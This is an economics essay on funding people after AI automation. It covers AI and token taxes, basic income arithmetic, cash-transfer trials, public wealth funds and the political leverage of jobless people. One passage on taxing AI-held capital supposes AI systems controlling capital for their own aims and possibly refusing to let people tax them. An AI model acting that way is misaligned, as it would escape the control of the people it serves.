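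Proposals for special taxes have multiplied. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists levies on data centres, chips, robotaxis and employers who automate, among others, and gives aims besides revenue, such as discouraging layoffs and checking the power of AI companies. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in August 2026 would charge major AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and developers usually charge by the token. The rates would rise automatically if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would fund new jobs in construction, child care and elder care.

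Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax, charged as a percentage added to the bill. Cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use, so they could check the developers' figures for the tax office. Because the tax applies where people use the AI, a country without its own AI companies could still collect it.

But Irwin and colleagues also want to exempt business use, for the same reason as Korinek and Lockwood. This removes most of the original argument for the tax, because a company that replaced its support staff with AI agents would owe nothing on them, and the tax would not make workers any cheaper relative to machines. Taxing business use would cover those agents, but it would also raise costs for firms that use AI to help their existing staff. ITIF adds that this would hurt small firms most.

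Tokens are also hard to count consistently. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that developers can redefine them, and cites an estimate that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. If a thousand tokens sold for ten cents, a tax of one cent per thousand would be 10% of the price. A year later, at that rate of decline, the same tokens would sell for a twentieth of a cent, and the tax would be 20 times the price. A tax set as a percentage of revenue avoids the problem because it doesn't require counting tokens.

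Robots are also hard to define, since a hotel's dishwasher, lift and booking software all do work that people used to do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes scholars who think such taxes would be hard to define, run and justify. The one policy widely called a robot tax, in South Korea, was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation. One evaluation suggested that the change might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

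Taxes on machines may be most useful early on. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz argue that these taxes can steer inventors towards tools that help workers, at least until labour has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving into manual jobs, which it suggests could happen soon.

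Economists disagree about what would be worth taxing in the long run. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect hardware to be the scarce factor, because anyone who owns a model can copy it onto as many machines as exist. The share of income going to AI software would then fall towards zero, so a token tax would raise almost nothing, while taxes on chips, robots and other capital would reach nearly all income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* instead predicts that firms will build robots until robots earn only an ordinary return, and that the lasting surplus will go to whoever owns the models. Korinek and Lockwood's rule does not require a government to know in advance who is right, because it taxes excess returns wherever they occur. But it would leave ordinary returns to hardware mostly untaxed until their owners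 spent them, whereas Growiec and colleagues would tax those returns earlier.

### When nobody consumes the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, AI systems produce most of the output and also use a growing share of it, for instance to build more data centres. The systems might control capital themselves or belong to a few people who already consume as much as they want and reinvest the rest. A consumption tax cannot reach output that no person consumes, so the government has to tax the capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this tax as a problem of harvesting a resource that is still growing.

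Suppose the AI systems' capital is worth $1,000 billion and grows by 20% in a year to $1,200 billion, after whatever they spend on their own aims. A 4% tax on that capital gives people $48 billion to consume and leaves $1,152 billion to grow. An 11% tax gives them $132 billion and leaves $1,068 billion. The higher rate pays people more each year for the first 14 years, and the lower rate pays more every year after that.

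The better rate depends on how people weigh the present against the future. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4% a year. The AI's productivity does not affect the best rate. If people care more about evening out consumption over time, they should take more at the start, because they will be much richer later. With standard values for that preference and 20% growth, the best rate is about 11%. Both rates apply to the whole stock of capital, so even the 4% tax takes about a quarter of the year's growth.

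If people still control the AI, Weinzierl finds this less radical than Korinek and Lockwood do. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and he thinks they do so partly to make the economic system seem legitimate, which would matter even more once a few owners had gained so much. If people do not control the AI, he cannot see why the AI would let them tax it. The model does not address this problem because it assumes that the government can collect the tax.

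### What a basic income would cost

A basic income of $12,000 a year for each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion. American GDP passed $31 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to VNBIS's *U.S. Economy in Q3 2025* (2026). It has grown quickly since, at an annual rate of 6.2% before adjusting for inflation in the latest quarter (BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)), and is now probably about $33 trillion. The basic income would cost about a tenth of that, and total taxes would have to rise by about two fifths to pay for it.

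Most people would get much of their tax back. Americans consume about two thirds of GDP, so a consumption tax of roughly 15% would cover payments of $12,000 a year to each adult. An adult who spends $40,000 a year would pay about $5,900 in tax, and one who spends $400,000 would pay about $59,000. The tax would equal the payment at around $82,000 of spending, which is the national average per adult when health care and the rental value of owned homes count as consumption. Those items are hard to tax, so the actual rate would have to be higher.

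A means-tested benefit looks far cheaper than a basic income but can leave people with the same amount of money. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone who earns $20,000 receives $2,000 and ends up with $22,000. Under a basic income with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings, the same person receives $12,000, pays $10,000 in tax and also ends up with $22,000. The basic income passes far more money through the budget, but anyone earning up to $24,000 ends up with the same amount under either system. However, everyone receives a basic income automatically, while people often fail to claim a means-tested benefit.

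A single American with no income besides the $12,000 payment would fall below the official poverty guideline, which was $15,650 in 2025. A cleaner on $23 an hour earns about $46,000 in a full-time year. To replace all pay, the state would have to distribute more than four times as much as the $12,000 payment would. The special taxes on AI now under discussion would raise far less. At the 3% rate in the House bill, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested, AI companies would need revenue of about $108 trillion a year to fund the $12,000 payment, more than three times the size of the American economy. Amodei has proposed raising capital gains tax as another possible source, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

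Full automation would make the payment easier to afford, provided that taxes reached the owners. With 40 machine units, a tenth of output in the 60-person economy is $5 an hour per person. With 940 units it is $50, which is more than anyone there earns by working. But the payment has to grow with the economy. If the government froze it at $12,000 while output rose tenfold, it would fall from 10% of output to 1%. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to capital income, and warn that owners would have a reason to lobby for slower increases.

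### What each kind of payment replaces

A job gives people income, bargaining power, something to do all day, and often company and a sense of purpose, and no single scheme replaces all of these.

| Scheme | Condition | Income | Power to refuse work | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | None | Same amount for everyone | Some | None |
| Means-tested benefit | Low income | For the poor only | Some, unless claimants must accept any job | None |
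| Wage subsidy | Having a job | Tops up pay | Little, because it ends with the job | Keeps some jobs going |
| Guaranteed job | Working for the state | A full wage | A good deal | Yes |
| Shorter hours | Having a job | Falls unless hourly pay rises | Some, by making workers scarcer | Spreads it among more people |
| Free public services | None, or need | Reduces the cash people need | Some | None |

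A basic income affects the cleaner's bargaining indirectly. She would receive the $12,000 whether she worked for the hotel, took the $16 job elsewhere or stayed at home, so the payment itself does not change the gap between the hotel's offer and the alternative. But she could afford to wait or to turn down the $16 job. If enough people turned down such jobs, employers offering them would have to pay more. If this raised her outside option from $16 to $18, her wage would rise from $20 to $21 where a robot costs $24.

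The higher outside option can also lead to her losing the job. If the robot cost $17, the hotel would have employed her at $16.50 before the basic income, but afterwards it would rent the robot. She would then have the $12,000 and her free time. A basic income therefore restores some power to refuse in the jobs that remain and softens the loss of the others. Pay could even fall in jobs that people enjoy, since someone with a secure income might play music for less.

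A wage subsidy keeps more jobs going. If the robot costs $24 an hour and the state adds $4 to each hour the cleaner works, her pay rises from $20 to $22 an hour and the hotel's cost falls from $20 to $18, so they split the subsidy equally. If her bargaining power were 0.2, she would keep only 80 cents of the $4. The same subsidy would save her job if the robot cost $14. If the robot cost $2, saving her job would take a subsidy of more than $14 an hour, and almost all of her pay would come from the state.

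Weinzierl still prefers large subsidies for work to a basic income, which he suspects would do little to help societies through the change. He would extend the subsidies to meaningful activities that are unpaid today. According to Korinek and Lockwood, the state should leave people free to choose whether to work if they can judge this for themselves. Paying only those who work makes sense if work brings benefits that people do not take into account, such as political stability, contact with others or a structure to their day. Amodei has also called for tax incentives for firms that keep their staff, and for wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job.

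Under a job guarantee, the state becomes the employer of last resort. A public job at $20 an hour would raise the cleaner's outside option from $16 to $20 and her hotel wage from $20 to $22. If a cheaper robot replaced her, she could still take the public job. In a poll by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research, which Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. An article in The American Prospect proposes using an AI tax to fund a programme modelled on Franklin Roosevelt's in the 1930s. Such jobs would be easy to justify in elder care, where people are still needed. With full automation, machines could do most of the guaranteed jobs for less.

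The economist Dean Baker argues for shorter hours. He notes that 300 million jobs at 20 hours a week involve as much work as 150 million jobs at 40 hours (Baker (2026), in *On the Money*). Total pay would also be the same unless the hourly wage rose. Baker expects rising productivity to pay for higher hourly wages, as it did after the Second World War, when unions were stronger and the minimum wage kept pace with productivity. He calculates that the minimum wage would now be nearly $28 an hour if it had kept pace since 1968.

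The price of machines limits all of these measures. A four-day week at full pay, one of the options Santens would give firms in place of an automation tax, would raise the cleaner's hourly pay from $20 to $25, and a $28 minimum wage would raise it further. Either would make the $24 robot cheaper than the cleaner, so both work best where machines still cost far more than people.

Free public services replace some of the things people buy with their wages. They matter most to bargaining in the United States, where many workers get health insurance through their jobs and risk losing it if they quit. Services also cost less to provide if machines do part of the work. But neither services nor cash can do much about a shortage of land. If every tenant in a crowded city receives $12,000 and nobody builds more homes, part of the money will go to landlords as higher rent.

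### What cash trials have found

Eva Vivalt and colleagues ran the American trial closest to the $12,000 payment. For three years from 2020, 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Compared with that group, the people who received $1,000 were about 2 percentage points less likely to work, worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and had about $1,500 a year less income apart from the payments. The researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs, which counts against the idea that a basic income lets people hold out for better work.

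Other trials found smaller effects on work, or none. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as the basic unemployment benefit, and let them keep it if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, although a change in benefit rules that year makes the comparison less reliable. They were also more satisfied with their lives. In Germany, 122 single people received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021 and kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group.

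The largest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month. In 44 villages the payments will last 12 years, in 80 they lasted two years, and another 71 received a single lump sum of about $500. After two years, researchers found that people in the villages that received money did not work less overall, but some had moved from wage jobs into their own businesses. Growiec and colleagues, surveying this research, conclude that payments generally have limited adverse effects on work and improve well-being and income security. They add that no country has yet adopted a permanent basic income.

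These trials mostly measure whether people who could get a job work less when they have another income, a question that does not arise when there are no jobs. In all four places, recipients lived among people who earned wages, and most could get a job themselves. Except in Kenya, there were too few recipients in each place to make employers raise pay or to change rents. Everyone knew that the payments would end, which is a strong reason not to give up a career. The money came from outside the group, so the trials did not test whether the tax could be collected. Nobody has tested what people do when a payment is their only income for life and their neighbours are in the same position, or whether taxpayers go on funding it.

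### Bruenig's case for the ordinary welfare state

Bruenig does not think governments need such a test, because they already support large numbers of people who do not work. He recommends the same remedies for people who lose their jobs to AI as for everyone else without a wage: unemployment benefit, and child allowances, child care, education and health care that do not depend on having a job. These programmes would cover more people if AI put more out of work. To stop wealth from concentrating, governments can raise taxes on particular industries and expand public ownership. He finds it odd that pollsters ask about special remedies for AI, and argues that more productive technology makes the existing ones easier to afford.

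Pensions are the best evidence for this. Social Security, the public pension system, pays the average retired American worker about $2,000 a month, twice the basic income costed above. More than 50 million people receive it, many of whom will never work again, and few people consider the program an experiment.

But Social Security also shows how closely existing programmes depend on wages. A tax on pay provides most of its money, and people normally need ten years of paid work to qualify for a pension of their own. Unemployment insurance requires a recent job, and in most American states it stops after about six months. These rules suit workers who move from one job to another, but they would exclude young people whom employers never hired, who have so far borne much of the loss of jobs in call centres and in heavily unionised areas. Bruenig's universal programmes would avoid these rules,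 but they would need revenue from consumption or capital to replace payroll taxes.

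## Shared ownership in place of wages

People could receive income from the machines as owners, rather than through taxes and payments that redistribute some of it afterwards. The British economist James Meade argued for this in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He expected automation to reduce workers' share of income. If a few people still owned nearly all the property, the result would be what he called a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise", in which automated industries needed few workers and everyone else competed for jobs serving the very rich, as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids.

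He doubted that unions or minimum wages could prevent it, because employers would hire fewer people at higher pay. Taxing the rich to support the poor would help, but he feared the high rates required would discourage work and investment. He put more hope in changing who owned property. He recommended that governments both spread it among households, for instance by taxing large inheritances, and own part of it themselves, paying everyone an equal "social dividend" from the profits.

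Meade wanted the state to hold its share free of debt. When British governments nationalised the coal mines and railways in the 1940s, they compensated the old owners with government bonds. Officials took over management, but much of the income still went to private investors as interest. Meade preferred the reverse, in which the state would collect part of companies' profits and private managers would go on running them. He later called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation".

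Suppose everyone in the 60-person economy has an equal stake in a fund that owns a tenth of the machines. The fund would pay each person $2 an hour when there are 40 machine units and $47 an hour when there are 940. The second amount is more than the $30 wage. Lawmakers have to keep raising a cash benefit to match a growing economy, but income from a fixed stake grows without a vote. Korinek and Lockwood value such stakes as insurance because the stakes pay little if AI falls short of expectations, when people still have wages, and a lot if AI transforms the economy.

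### Accounts, employee shares, funds and promises

The simplest way to spread ownership is to give each person an account with shares in it. A 2025 American law created such accounts for children, and the government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The money has to go into index funds, which hold small amounts of many companies' shares. At 4% a year after inflation, $1,000 roughly doubles by the child's eighteenth birthday, and someone who then spent only the returns would get about $80 a year. An income of $12,000 a year would take $300,000, so the government would have had to deposit about $148,000 at birth.

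A legislature can't easily take back shares that people hold in their own names, but people can sell them. In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of buyers acquired much of Russian industry. A rule that let people spend the dividends but not sell the shares would prevent this, though it would also keep them from using those savings in an emergency.

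Employee ownership ties shares to a job. The American lawyer Louis Kelso argued from the 1950s that machines were taking over production and that workers would need capital of their own. He devised the employee stock ownership plan, in which a trust buys shares for a company's staff, often with borrowed money that the company repays out of later profits, so the staff don't need any savings. But the plan leaves out people the company never hired. If Waymo gave all its stock to its staff, taxi drivers who lost fares to it would get none. The more a company automated, the fewer people would share its profits. Employees also risk losing their savings and their wages together, as staff at the energy company Enron did when it collapsed in 2001.

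A public wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state holds for its people. It covers everyone and keeps the shares off the market. Its weakness is that politicians control the payments.

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) sets out the idea, measuring profits against world output. If a company promised half of its annual profits above 1% of world output, the threshold would be about $1.2 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion in a year would then give away $400 billion, about $50 for each person in the world. No company has come close to the threshold, so the promise costs nothing to make today. It would also pay out nothing if the gains from automation were spread over a hundred companies that each earned $200 billion.

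Companies can also renegotiate how they share profits. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess to go to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025, before any investor had reached it, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company instead.

### Alaska's dividend

Much of Alaska's oil lies under state-owned land, so oil companies pay the state royalties. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of this income into a Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. The first deposit was $734,000, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to the corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026).

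Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund. A formula in state law determined the amount until 2016, when the state was very short of money. The legislature approved the usual transfer, an estimated $1.362 billion, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half of what they had expected, according to *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). In that case, a state senator and two former legislators challenged the cut, and the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto (Alaska Department of Law, *Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). The constitution protects the savings, but by default it sends the income to the state's general budget, where the dividend competes with all other spending.

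The formula is still in the law, but lawmakers ignore it. Under it, each person would have received more than $3,650 in 2026. A House committee voted 6–5 to pay the full amount, mostly from a reserve that can be spent only with a three-quarters vote of both chambers, but the committee's leaders immediately said the full payment would not happen (Sabbatini (2026), in *First the House budget had no PFD*). That October, Alaskans got $1,200, including a $200 energy payment that the state could afford because the Iran war had raised oil prices (Sabbatini (2026), in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*). Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years (Brooks (2025), in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*).

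Most of the money withdrawn from the fund now pays for public services. State law limits the yearly withdrawal to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. In the year to June 2026, the state withdrew $3.8 billion and spent $685 million of it, or 18%, on the 2025 dividend. That same year, lawmakers skipped a transfer of about $1.5 billion meant to protect the principal from inflation.

Alaska has no state income tax, and introducing one was an alternative to cutting the dividend. Walker's veto cost a millionaire and a person with no other income about $1,000 each, while an income tax that raised as much would have taken most of the money from people who earned more.

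### Norway's fund

The Norwegian state collects oil money through taxes and its own stakes in oil fields, and invests it abroad through a sovereign wealth fund. The finance ministry sets the fund's strategy, and the central bank, Norges Bank, manages the investments. In mid-2026 the fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner, roughly $2.3 trillion, with 72.1% of it in shares (Norges Bank Investment Management, *The investments*, 2026). It owns part of more than 8,500 companies (Free Malaysia Today, *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund says it earned US$103bil in Q3*, 2025).

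Norway's government spends money from its fund through the ordinary budget instead of sending citizens cheques. A guideline limits this spending to 3% of the fund a year, down from 4% originally (NewsinEnglish.no). The aim is to spend only what the fund earns, which averaged 4.3% a year after inflation and costs between 1998 and 2025 (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*). In its 2026 budget, the government proposed taking 579.4 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund, to cover 26.8% of public spending (Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*). *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian Government, 2026) lowered the withdrawal to 2.7% of the fund.

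Norwegian politicians have followed their spending rule more closely than Alaskan politicians have followed theirs. Norway's rule is easier to follow because its limit is a percentage of the fund, so politicians can spend more whenever the fund grows. Even so, the 2026 withdrawal was equal to about an eighth of the mainland economy. Norway also pays for the rest of its budget with high taxes, while Alaska's fund supplies about two thirds of the state's general revenue. A country that had lost most of its wage taxes would be more like Alaska. Its fund would have to pay for schools and hospitals as well as personal incomes, and lawmakers would have to choose between them each year.

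### How large the fund would have to be

Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need roughly $80 trillion to cover that. This is nearly half of what all American households were worth in late 2025, which was about $175 trillion on Federal Reserve estimates, including homes and pensions.

The largest fund now under discussion in the United States is much smaller. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public half the stock of the biggest AI companies, a stake his office values at $7 trillion. The table compares the funds per person and shows what each could provide if the state paid out the entire yearly withdrawal in cash.

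| Fund | Assets per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $134,000 | $5,800 |
| Norway | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Sanders's bill | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Needed for $12,000 per US adult | $300,000 | $12,000 |

Norway is a large oil exporter with only about 5.6 million people. After three decades of saving, its fund could pay each of them slightly less than the basic income costed above, if the government found other money for the quarter of its budget that the fund now covers. Even if the American government took all the AI companies' stock instead of half, a 4% payout would give each adult about $2,100 a year.

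A government could also build up a fund gradually. If the United States put in 1% of GDP, about $330 billion, every year, and the fund earned 4% after inflation and paid out nothing, it would reach $80 trillion in about 60 years. With a return of 8%, which automation might make possible, it would take about 40 years.

### Buying before the price rises

The price of a share already reflects what investors expect. Suppose a share in the companies that would own the machines will be worth $1,000 if full automation arrives and $50 if it does not. Ignoring interest, the share costs about $145 when investors think the chance of automation is 10%, and $905 when they think it is 90%. If automation arrives, a fund that bought at $145 ends up with almost seven times its money, while one that bought at $905 gains about 10%.

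Buying shares early is not a bargain on average. If automation never came, the early fund would lose about two thirds of its money. But people would then still earn wages that the government could tax, so the loss would come when the public could best afford it. A government that waited until automation came would also find it harder to pay for the shares, because its tax revenue now comes largely from wages.

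The public could still pay too much for its shares. Cisco made much of the internet's equipment, and investors who bought its shares at their peak in March 2000 waited until December 2025 for the price to recover, even though the internet had spread as widely as they had hoped. A fund could also own the wrong companies. If Bruenig is right that competition will keep AI developers' margins thin, the profits will go to firms that use AI, such as supermarkets that have replaced their cashiers, and a fund that held only developers' shares would miss them.

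Managers of a fund that holds a little of everything do not have to guess which companies would gain from automation. Index funds and Norway's fund work roughly this way. Alaska's managers choose more actively, and they have held relatively few "expensive software and technology stocks". Their fund returned 6.63% in the second half of 2025, against 7.30% for a comparable passive index, although it did better than the index over ten years. Caution about expensive shares may be good investing, but it makes the fund weaker insurance against automation, because those shares would probably gain the most.

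### The proposals of 2026

Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Covered companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days. The fund holding the stock would pay out 5% of its value each year, starting with more than $1,000 for everyone in America. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported the 50% transfer (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

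The $7 trillion depends on how much the tax covers. Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $7.7 trillion, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*. Half of that is less than $4 trillion, and Alphabet and Meta would keep their non-AI businesses. The rest of the $7 trillion would presumably come from companies that make chips or run data centres.

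Young AI companies also tend to spend their cash on growth instead of paying it to shareholders. To pay out 5% a year, the fund might have to sell 5% of its shares a year, which would halve the public's stake in about 14 years. Payments could still rise if share prices grew faster than the fund sold shares. The bill's summary says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if they lost value. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if prices halved, people who relied on $1,000 a year would receive $500.

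Each company would pay the tax once, but new companies would owe it as soon as they grew large enough. An investor who puts in $100 and expects to lose half of the stake if the company succeeds needs it to be worth $200 before the tax to break even. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a surprise levy on existing wealth does little harm if nobody expects another one, but they prefer that governments use tax revenue to buy stakes. The cash-flow tax described earlier would also avoid discouraging investment, since at a rate of 40% the government in effect buys a 40% stake without voting rights.

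President Donald Trump has also spoken of giving Americans a "partnership" in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In June, no legal mechanism for this existed (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). A month later, OpenAI was reported to have discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6.

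The administration has made 30 deals for stakes in companies, worth $27 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026). In the best-known deal, it converted $8.9 billion of grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 10% stake at $20.47 a share, and the price later reached about $120 (Better Than Random's *Wind of change*). The gain of roughly $43 billion would come to a one-time payment of about $125 per American. Schena notes that income from these holdings goes to the government with no defined use, so none of it is set aside for people who lose work to AI.

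OpenAI proposed its own version in April, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in the broader economy as well as in AI companies, which avoids the risk of holding shares only in AI developers. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" (OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. If the rate were about 5%, Anthropic would open the existing investment accounts to more people and let them hold stakes in AI companies. It mentions wealth funds and equity sharing only for unprecedented unemployment, where it is less sure of the right answer. Sanders cites Anthropic as having proposed national wealth funds, but when Anthropic included them in an earlier list, it warned that the list's contents were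 not necessarily the company's positions.

Sanders compares his fund with Norway's and Alaska's. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries that pay for those funds. Norway and Alaska controlled their oil before any company drilled for it, whereas private investors paid for the AI companies. Sanders replies that the companies did use a public resource, the "accumulated knowledge, creativity and labor of mankind", without paying for it (Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*). Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the same claim. This is a reasonable argument for some payment, but it doesn't show that the share should be 50%. Much of the writing and art the companies used also came from people outside the United States, who would receive nothing.

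The British MP Liam Byrne has a proposal closer to the oil model. His National AI Dividend Fund would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value (Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*). Data centres in Britain need connections to the electricity grid, and some companies have been offered dates as late as 2033. A government able to supply a connection sooner could ask for shares in return. Investors would agree to the price in advance, so the arrangement would not deter them as a levy might, but the fund could never collect more than the connection was worth to them.

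### Income without control

A share normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote on how to run the company, but founders and governments can separate the two. The American government's stake in Intel came with no votes or board seats. Founders can instead keep votes without the income. If a company's founders held one special share that carried 50.1% of the vote, they could sell or give away all their other shares and still decide almost every question.

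If a public fund acquired half of that company's ordinary shares, and those shares had equal votes, it would receive roughly half of any dividends but cast only about a quarter of the votes. The founders could still outvote it. Sanders wants the government to have as many seats on each company's board as the other owners, which would require a law overriding arrangements like this one.

Without votes, a fund also has little protection for its income. The people in control could reinvest every dollar of profit for decades instead of paying dividends. The fund could raise cash by selling shares, but only at the price buyers would pay for shares without votes.

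One objection to giving the fund votes is that this only moves concentrated control from founders to the state. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners would manage the public's shares in every large AI company. The president would nominate them from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals conflict. For example, an AI system that replaces call-centre staff harms workers but raises the value of the fund. The fund would also own half of each competitor, and a shareholder in all the firms in an industry earns more when those firms do not undercut one another.

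A state that profits from AI companies may regulate them less strictly. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes overlook their benefits to civic life. Founders also hold highly concentrated control, and voters can at least replace the politicians who choose a commission.

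The strength of the objection depends on the size and spread of the fund's holdings. Norway's fund can hold at most 10% of the voting shares in almost all companies, and it invests only abroad, so no Norwegian government can use it to run Norwegian industry. An American fund modeled on it could collect a small share of the profits of thousands of companies, and Congress could still regulate AI companies through safety laws and competition policy without owning them. But a 10% limit would also reduce the income. If the AI companies in Sanders's bill are worth $14 trillion in total, a 10% stake would pay each American about $200 a year.

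A fund could also keep a large stake and pass the votes to the citizens it holds the shares for. Seven commissioners would then have much less power. But small shareholders seldom vote, and a few organisations advising millions of inattentive voters could end up deciding for them.

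## Whether people without jobs could make owners share

Taxes on owners, basic incomes and public funds all need a government that keeps collecting the money and paying it out. Most owners would rather keep the money, so someone has to be able to make them pay. The fourth step of the pessimistic argument is that workers have no other means of pressure as strong as refusing to work. If so, people would lose their political influence along with their jobs, and owners could in time undo any scheme that replaced wages.

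### Why elites gave poor people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that fear of revolution led the rich men who ran nineteenth-century Europe to share power with people who would want to tax them. Britain gave the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

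Handouts would have cost the elite less than extending the vote, but poor people had no reason to believe that the handouts would continue once the threat of revolution had passed. Suppose a poor person has an income of 10 a year, or 16 if the government redistributes as much as it can. A revolution would destroy some wealth but leave each poor person with 13 a year permanently. Revolutions can succeed only in some years, such as after a war or during a slump, and the elite redistributes only in those years. If one year in ten is like this, handouts raise the average income to 10.6, so poor people do better by revolting. The vote is a better offer because it lets a poor majority set taxes every year and receive 16. If eight years in ten are like this, handouts raise the average to 14.8, which is enough to prevent a revolution without extending the vote.

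Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had the best-organised workers in Europe, got welfare programmes from Bismarck's government long before it became a democracy in 1919. They accept that women won the vote mainly because social values changed.

Later research supports much of this account. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat to each European government between 1820 and 1938, and found strong support for the theory.

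In 1830, two years before Britain's parliamentary reform of 1832, farm workers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Voters who had experienced these riots at first hand then backed politicians who favoured reform, according to Aidt et al. (2015). But Aidt and Franck found that demonstrations, meetings and petitions influenced how members of Parliament voted on the reform itself, while violence did not. People without jobs can take part in all three of these peaceful activities. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

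In this theory, the threat of revolt makes the elite share its wealth. Strikes added to the pressure in some countries, including Sweden in 1909, but the elite feared losing its property. Automation would make that property more worth seizing, since machines can go on producing whoever holds them, and it would widen the gap between rich and poor, which in the model makes revolt more tempting. But automation could also make revolt hopeless, and the model's elite redistributes nothing in years when a revolution cannot succeed. People with no vote, facing a police force they could never overcome, would therefore receive no redistribution even if they still had jobs.

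### States that do not need workers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten a leader's hold on power, through elections or revolt. A government that relies on taxes from work gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its people more productive. If AI did the work, the money would come from companies, which supplied only 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect that parents might still want human teachers, but that governments would have no financial reason to fund schools.

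Drago and Laine name this problem after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer people and slower growth than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine think the AI version would be worse, because oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop other industries, and because oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. They add that a country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals.

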